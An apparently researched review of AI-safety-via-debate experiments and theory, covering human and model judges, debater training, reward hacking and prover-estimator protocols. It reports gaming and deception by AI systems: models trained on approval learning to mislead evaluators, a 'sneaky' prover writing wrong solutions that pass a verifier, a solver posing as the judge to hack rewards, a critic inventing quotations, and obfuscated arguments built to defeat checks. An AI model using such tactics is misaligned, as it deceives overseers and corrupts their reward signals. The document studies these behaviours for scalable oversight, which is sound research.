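People's accuracy rose 16 points after debate, but this may overstate how much debate helped. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen about nine points if the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could be chance with only about a hundred people in each condition. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

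When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, weighting each by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent for individuals to 65.3 percent. Letting the participants discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

The models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 to 8 percent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20 percent. The instructions also asked the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the instruction to hold it. The results for models without an assigned belief are therefore easier to interpret.

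Panels of models did not reliably improve on a single judge, and seven judges were no better than three. In panels of copies of one model, judges with a correct minority view switched to the majority's view more often than judges with a mistaken one. With three judges, 26 percent of the correct minority judges switched, compared with 18 percent of the mistaken ones. When the panel mixed different models and personas, the mistaken minority judges switched more often.

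### Models that try to agree

All the debates so far required two models to hold on to opposite answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has two different models work together to resolve a disagreement. They first answer a hard question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, the particular premise or step that causes the disagreement, and each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and decides.

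The researchers used graduate-level and expert questions and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. They compared their method with a debate in which neither model could switch, and with double consultancy, in which both models explained their answers without reading each other's.

| Pair of models | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Collaborative resolution |
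|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The judge alone had to choose from the full list of options, while a judge who had seen the two candidate answers could choose between those two. Guessing between them would be right half the time, so debate gave these judges no benefit beyond the candidate answers themselves. Debate also did worse than double consultancy, so the exchange of arguments did more harm than good here. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma 3 model, were very weak compared with the debaters. Jiang and colleagues found that a stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with their collaborative method.

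Collaboration scored highest on average, but that score mostly reflects how often the two models settled on the right answer. They agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The models sometimes settled on the wrong answer, and GPT-4o in particular switched easily, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more than with collaboration, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model was stronger.

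Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason in good faith. Debate was designed for agents that might not, and it relies on the opponent's incentive to expose a falsehood. If both models agree on a falsehood, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement can't protect against it. The selection of questions also removed every case in which both models were initially wrong.

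### When debate beats the judge alone

Debate usually beats consultancy because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge hears from no one else. Debate's advantage over an unaided judge depends on what the debaters can tell the judge. A judge who hasn't read the story that a question is about starts near 50 percent accuracy and learns a lot from a verified quotation. A judge who can see the whole question starts with what it already knows, and the debaters can offer only reasoning that it has to assess for itself. Carro and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason why their model judges gained less than those in the QuALITY experiments.

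Hidden text also almost guarantees the debaters an advantage, since a model that has read the story will nearly always answer better than one that hasn't. In February 2026, Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako moved to coding and reasoning tasks, where models generated the answers being debated. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks without hidden text, debate brought no gain when the critic was no better at this than the judge.

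A large advantage may not help either, if the judge can't follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is intermediate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small open models may be too weak to evaluate what it writes. Human judges gained from debate even though the gap was presumably largest for them, so the gap can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from small language models in more ways than ability.

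## Training language models on the outcome of debates

Irving and colleagues made their 2018 claims about agents trained by self-play. Prompted debaters have had no such training, so their debates can show whether a transcript helps a judge, but not how a model changes after thousands of verdicts have rewarded whatever arguments win.

Training runs can show this, and they can also test the assumption that debate is needed only during training. Researchers can ask the trained model a question without an opponent or judge and see whether it answers better than it did before training.

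### Debaters that trained to win

Anthropic (2023) described an early design in which debaters learned by self-play and the judge trained extensively on debates about questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this attempt did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy, but that their own did.

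Their debaters were copies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in a version that could read a whole QuALITY story. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of the New York students' debates and of Khan's debates between GPT-4 models. As in those studies, the researchers assigned the debaters their answers and the judge couldn't see the story. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained further on human verdicts from the same two studies. Without that training it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although only half of them were right.

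The training data came from debates that branch:

1. A program picks one of the two debaters as the target.
2. Each time the target speaks, it writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. After two rounds the debate has four endings. The judge reads each one and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. The value of a speech is the average confidence over the endings that follow from it.

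Suppose one opening speech leads to endings with 70 and 50 percent confidence, and the other to endings with 40 and 20 percent. The two openings are then worth 0.6 and 0.3. The researchers turned a pair of values, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that the first speech is better:

1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (r₁ − r₂)))

In this case it is about 89 percent. Arnesen and colleagues then trained the model by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The standard version uses only which text won, but they also used the size of the difference, so that a clear win counted for more than a narrow one. They ran this training twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches about 1,252 questions.

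The debater's win rate against other versions from the same training run rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Both debaters were copies of one model, so for accuracy to rise, training must have helped the copy arguing for the correct answer more. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

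The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the model they started from. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves and quoted less, though the change in quoting was barely significant. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no extra training as a judge. Debaters that won with the original judge also tended to win with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had partly learned what works on one particular judge.

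Rebuttals contributed little to the result. In double consultancy, where neither side replies to the other, the judge was right 75 percent of the time, against 77 percent for debate and 68 percent for a single consultant, averaged over all versions. One-round debates worked as well as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from letting the judge compare two cases directly. Having an opponent during training may also make tricks less effective, since a speech without evidence looks worse next to one that has some.

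This is good evidence that training debaters to win doesn't have to mislead the judge, but weaker evidence about the original proposal. The model was trained to defend false answers as often as true ones, and nobody tested whether it became better at answering questions itself. It also had little opportunity to become unstable, because it was trained for only two short rounds, both starting from the same imitation model. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters, and their only advantage over it was having read the story.

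### What approval teaches a model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the kind of training that debate is supposed to improve on, in which the model is rewarded for human approval and no opponent argues against it. On question-answering and programming tasks, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers trained a model with a different one, given only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The new reward did not encourage better explanations, and when the model answered questions, evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure."

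A debate reward is also a form of approval, since the debater earns it by convincing a judge. Any protection it offers has to come from the opponent, which must make a false answer harder to defend than a true one. The experiment with the true reward adds a second difficulty, since the honest side may lose with a correct solution if the judge can't follow the explanation.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that were both correct and easy to check. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school math problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, correct solutions always received a higher reward than wrong ones, and among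 correct solutions, the reward rose with the verifier's rating. In the sneaky role, wrong solutions received the higher reward, so the prover was trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

Training alternated between the two models. The verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions using a mixture from earlier rounds, and the prover then learned to convince the new verifier. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also checked the helpful solutions more accurately, though the prover was not trained on their judgments. But they checked the sneaky solutions less accurately as the errors became subtler.

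A model trained only for correctness got more answers right than the helpful prover, but its solutions were hard for people to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a "legibility tax." Even without an opponent, the helpful prover still answered better than the model they had started with.

The results suggest that a small model can stand in for a hurried person as the audience in training, an assumption most debate experiments make. But the method needs known answers to reward the prover and train the verifier, and debate is meant for questions without them. The verifier also sees one solution at a time, as in consultancy. It learns to resist tricks through repeated training against the sneaky prover, whereas in most debate experiments the judge stays fixed and the opponent has to expose the trick during the debate. Training a debater to defend assigned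 falsehoods may likewise produce a model that is good at deceiving people. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this by letting debaters choose their answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about the stable outcome of their game, assuming that the verifier fixes its strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. The game is in this kind of stable outcome, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts them, and no prover can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to find such an equilibrium efficiently.

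### Testing the reward before training on it

Before training a model on a judge's verdicts, researchers can check whether the verdicts are right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does this without training any model on the rewards it studies. A proposer answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and both argue. The judge sees the whole task and marks the answer correct or incorrect, as it would if the mark were a reward. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

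The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a computer can check. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. F1 combines precision and recall, and Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback used it for critiques. A judge that approves every answer gets a low macro-F1 even if most answers are correct.

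| Task | Debater (tasks solved alone) | Judge (tasks solved alone) | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
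| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved was 7 to 10 points lower with debate. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, which only withholds a reward.

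In the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critic had no advantage over the judge, the judge also did less of its own checking in debates. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had checked for itself in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates. In the other debates it mostly summarized what the proposer and critic had said. Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement.

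In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same research that they rewrote in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead write that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. Five pairings are too few to distinguish this explanation from the one about the critic's advantage. A commenter on the post objected that a critic that is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an adversary. The researchers accepted the objection and want to test zero-sum debate under optimization.

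Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied optimization without changing a model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model judged every ending. The researchers could then calculate which solutions a stronger or weaker optimizer would choose against a stronger or weaker critic. At the limit, the solver picks the answer a with the highest value of

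min over critiques c of J(a, c)

where J is the judge's estimate that the answer is correct. In other words, it picks the answer that does best after its most damaging critique.

When the solver optimized against the judge alone on programming problems, it won more often but was correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. The 2018 debate proposal relies on an opponent that keeps improving, but a critic that chose its most damaging critique did not measurably improve accuracy over one that gave a random critique. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

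The experiment's main analysis covered only 28 questions. Picking the best of many samples can't find a strategy that the model would almost never produce by itself. This method also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on the others.

### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

Later in 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the reinforcement learning itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts are the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton had also worked on the company's 2024 comparison of weak judges, which involved no training.

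A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. It played two roles, Alice and Bob, and learned from both. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob read it and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

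The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model without Bob, and again with the correct answers as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true ones. The judge model could solve 66.7 percent of these problems by itself, so the model in training had become more accurate than its judge. The trained model's accuracy was measured on Alice's first solution, which she writes before Bob has said anything, so the result is the most direct evidence so far that training on debates can improve a model that later answers alone.

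The two-point gain is small, and it comes from only four debate runs with slightly different rules and three runs without Bob. Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent. They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had begun to add remarks to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These remarks appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

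With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. In ordinary use, staying there may matter more than how high the peak is, because nobody can tell when to stop training without correct answers to check against.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 69 of those and 28 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 71 percent of the time, but its coefficient is only about 0.14 because it hardly distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and remained stable for much longer with him.

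#### Whether the game settled

Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle through strategies instead of improving. Steady win rates can't rule this out, because both players may be changing at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore had each version of Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through training, and Bob until about 25 percent. After that the win rates held roughly steady, without clear cycles. But each version played only opponents from within 5 percent of the training run, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

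Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to keep the game balanced. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favors long texts. The researchers believe that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless something restricts them. The word limit prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length, even when that would have helped the judge. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained for longer than they needed to without Bob.

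#### An honest solver and a less honest critic

Alice's tricks mostly disappeared in the debate runs, but Bob did not become honest. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he almost never conceded, because his reward always came from Alice losing. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, and he also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a number had to be real.

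The problem was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals can thus be useful in training when the judge is weak, although they did not improve the verdicts in the May study.

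In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started very low but rose to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. One early solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." This shows that the reward can override an instruction. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to deceive without being told to, which Kenton and colleagues did not test.

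The judge may have limited how much Bob learned. When his reward was based on the correct answers, Bob learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well. When it depended instead on convincing the fixed judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade. In Google DeepMind's 2024 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had also often failed to use a sound refutation.

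Critics that did not train along with Alice were no better than having no critic, which conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimizing the critic adds nothing. Tricks that work on many questions may explain the difference. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the problems, learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. A solver in a long training run can find such a trick and keep using it, so a critic that never changes may fall behind. An Alice who picks from 50 solutions to one question has less opportunity to do this.

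### Runs that did not settle on honest play

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar run by another team at about the same time, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and easier math problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems and recognize errors, so the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the two runs had different results. Both experiments show that a debate reward can improve the solver's answers while teaching the critic to mislead.

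Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a newer version of debate. A prover splits a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, an estimator estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover chooses which to pursue. At the end, a more capable model, standing in for a human judge, checks a claim that should be easy to check. The estimator was trained to make its probabilities accurate, and the prover was trained by reinforcement learning to find claims the estimator had misjudged.

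Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's errors rose and fell without lasting improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward remained near or below zero, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. In a sample from a trained model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50 percent at every level, although it could read the whole story.

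Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can exist in theory while the usual training methods fail to reach it. They may be right, but their experiment is too small to establish this. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the largest model, with 8 billion, took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. If the prover barely changed, it is also impossible to tell from the run which strategy it would have learned. Guan and Hou do not think the result refutes the theory. They recommend first getting reliable verdicts and coherent smaller claims, then training the estimator separately before the two models play each other.

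## How the theory of debate was revised

The prover and estimator that Guan and Hou tried to train come from a revised theory of debate. The 2018 theorem assumes that a debater can always tell which part of a false argument contains the mistake, as Bob could when he counted primes. The human debates about physics had shown that debaters sometimes can't, and researchers have since looked for rules that let the honest debater win even then.

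### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument." Both debaters know its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. But the argument is so long, and each step so plausible, that neither can find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the idea with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number by repeated halving.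 Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving that the quick test works.

The halving strategy of the 2018 theorem fails against such arguments. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, one of them is wrong, and Bob has no idea which. He has to guess which half to attack in each of ten rounds, until one step is left for the judge to check. On average, he reaches the wrong step in one debate out of 1,024, and Alice wins the rest. An honest debater with 1,024 correct steps would win every time, so the verdicts barely distinguish Alice from an honest debater. Even after 1,024 debates with random guesses, there is a 37 percent chance that Bob has never reached the wrong step, and by then the judge has checked as many steps as the argument contains.

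A debater can build such an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, then claims both A and "A implies F." In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether A is true. A slightly more elaborate version splits each claim in two again, so that one of four is false, then one of eight, and so on.

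Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments could look much the same. One honest argument had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes from a small group of skilled debaters.

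An expert may reject an argument's conclusion because of experience with many similar problems, without knowing which step is wrong. That experience is hard to convey to a layperson. Debate is designed to verify step-by-step reasoning, but much of what a trained model knows may come from patterns in data.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater could write out a complete proof that a judge could check using random choices. The theorems that assumed debaters with unlimited computation had covered PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. If the proof is short enough to write out, developers could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a person check every step.

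Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look as good as a sound one unless somebody examines all of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 theorem's other two limits were that it involved exponentially long computations and did not allow for chance. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dealt with both in a version they call doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the judge does far less. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation.

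The revised theory treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can question but can't look inside. Some famous theorems show that a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful prover, but they no longer hold when the computation consults a black box. Verification becomes possible again with two competing debaters. The debaters use what they have learned about people to predict how people would answer, and only the judge consults actual people.

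In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This works against the 1,024-step argument because a person could now judge every step, and Bob can predict their judgment. He can therefore go through all the steps and find the mistake without guessing. Alice can't hide the mistake in a claim about trillions of possible factors, because a person couldn't check that claim as a single step.

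The disadvantage is that the debaters have to write out a long argument. A model that writes a legal contract would have to justify every passage in enough detail for a person to check it, even though people would look at only a few sentences. The method doesn't apply if an argument that people can follow is too long for the debaters to write out.

#### Steps that involve chance

Many human judgments vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn and excludes those with clear methodological flaws. Raters may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice states a probability, say 75 percent, that a person would call it flawed.

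The debaters then draw an outcome with that probability, using a method neither should be able to rig. Each asks an independent copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Because 0.3 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. If either number is random, the result is too, so Alice can't pick a convenient series of outcomes, as she could under the 2018 rules.

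Alice can still misstate the probability. If Bob objects, the debate stops and the judge asks many raters whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 percent.

The judge can't detect very small misstatements, and in some procedures these add up. Suppose a plan must pass 1,000 separate checks and has a 99.9 percent chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing them all is 37 percent. If Alice misstates each probability as 99.8 percent, a difference raters would hardly notice, the overall chance falls to 14 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is K-Lipschitz for some small number K, which means that if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K × δ. The procedure with 1,000 checks would need a K of more than 230.

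The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol draws about 20 million samples (192 × (150K)² × log 100). The theorem is about how the number grows, so it gives little indication of how many answers a practical version would need.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and they leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly. After training, they would keep running the debate without human judges and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model could answer alone.

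### Betting on where the mistake is

To avoid writing out the whole argument, debaters have to split claims into smaller ones again, which brings back the problem of the hidden mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A debate goes like this:

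1. Alice gives a yes-or-no answer, and Bob states a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and offers subclaims that should settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives a provisional verdict on the claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier estimate was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other direction. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
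5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the next round is about that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob had to point to the false one, he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 90 percent probability of being true, but gives the claim as a whole a probability of zero.

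Alice now has to bet against one of these estimates. If she says that 90 percent is too low and the subclaim turns out to be true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it turns out to be false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

and betting in the other direction also gives zero. To make money she would have to know something about where the mistake is. She also misses a reward at the start of the debate, which she receives only when a draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

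Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. It constructs him step by step, using the true answers to correct his estimates, and nobody has those answers for the questions that matter. The bound on Bob's extra work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

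#### When an honest prover can win

Bob's strategy causes trouble if Alice is telling the truth. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob still says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can win only a small bet. Her true argument looks almost the same as the false one with a single hidden mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means that the conclusion can hold despite some mistakes.

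The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, such as 8 out of 12. Overturning any 2 of the 8 always removes the majority. If the 2 are chosen at random, each of the 8 has a 25 percent chance of being overturned, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The table applies the definition to similar cases and compares how many debates training needs, up to a constant factor, to get a useful signal. It assumes three levels of subclaims, so this number is ρ³.

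| How the claim depends on 12 subclaims | ρ | Debates needed, in proportion to ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 must be true | 12 | 1,728 |
| Most must be true, and 8 are | 4 | 64 |
| Most must be true, and all 12 are | 2 | 8 |

Splitting each claim into 12 subclaims over three levels gives 1,728 claims at the bottom. The case in the first row therefore needs no fewer debates than it would if the debater picked subclaims at random, while arguments with spare evidence need far fewer.

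Stability limits how well Bob can hide a large lie. If his estimate for the main claim is off by 0.8 and ρ is 4, then either one of his subclaim estimates is off by at least 0.2 or his estimates contradict each other. An honest Alice follows the largest error down through the subclaims until human judgment exposes it. The errors may shrink by a factor of ρ at each level, so the rewards grow by the same factor, and a late win outweighs all her earlier losses.

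The prover gains nothing from obfuscation, whether or not the argument is stable. A stable argument guarantees an honest prover a certain average reward, and a prover who often gives wrong answers gets less than that against a good estimator. A prover who has only unstable arguments loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but makes it less useful. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with software and using debate for less exact evidence.

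An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the paper, found and corrected the error. The old definition used each subclaim's probability conditional on other subclaims, while the July 2026 version limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes commented that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

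### Later versions, with and without an opponent

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the reward in a single debate is an imperfect sign of who is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question, including the worst case. It also makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger result than the 2025 equilibrium. It covers the same class of sufficiently stable problems, so the protocol still can't handle true but delicate arguments.

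Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They remove the opponent and have the judge question a single model. Other researchers had already proved that this fails for some computations that rely on a black box. If the result depends on all of the black box's answers, the judge has to check every one.

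Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers change. If a result holds despite errors in 1 percent of the answers, a model has to falsify more than 1 percent of them to prove a false result. In that case, 300 random checks would miss all the false answers less than 5 percent of the time. The model also has to show that it asked the right questions and commit to its answers in advance, so that it can't adjust them to the checks.

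This condition is similar to stability, and both exclude the 1,024-step argument that a single mistake can overturn. Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same view in 2020, writing that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough that only many mistakes could make it wrong. The later theorems make this precise and give rules for using robustness when it exists.

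### Few tests with language models

Guan and Hou's small training runs are the most direct test of prover-estimator debate so far, and neither of their models learned much. In Kenton and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, Bob stated no probabilities and nobody split the solution into subclaims, so those results provide little evidence about whether the new rules prevent obfuscation.

For such experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving Bob several training updates for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Bob could express his uncertainty through the probabilities a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false," or through repeated samples. If the theorem's conditions hold, experimenters could also use Alice's average reward to tell whether training had worked.

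An experiment would need long arguments and several rounds for obfuscation to appear, but most debate experiments have used short exchanges about QuALITY stories.

### What a safety argument would need from experiments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out how debate could contribute to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They imagine a somewhat superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. A second copy works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and returns a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center.

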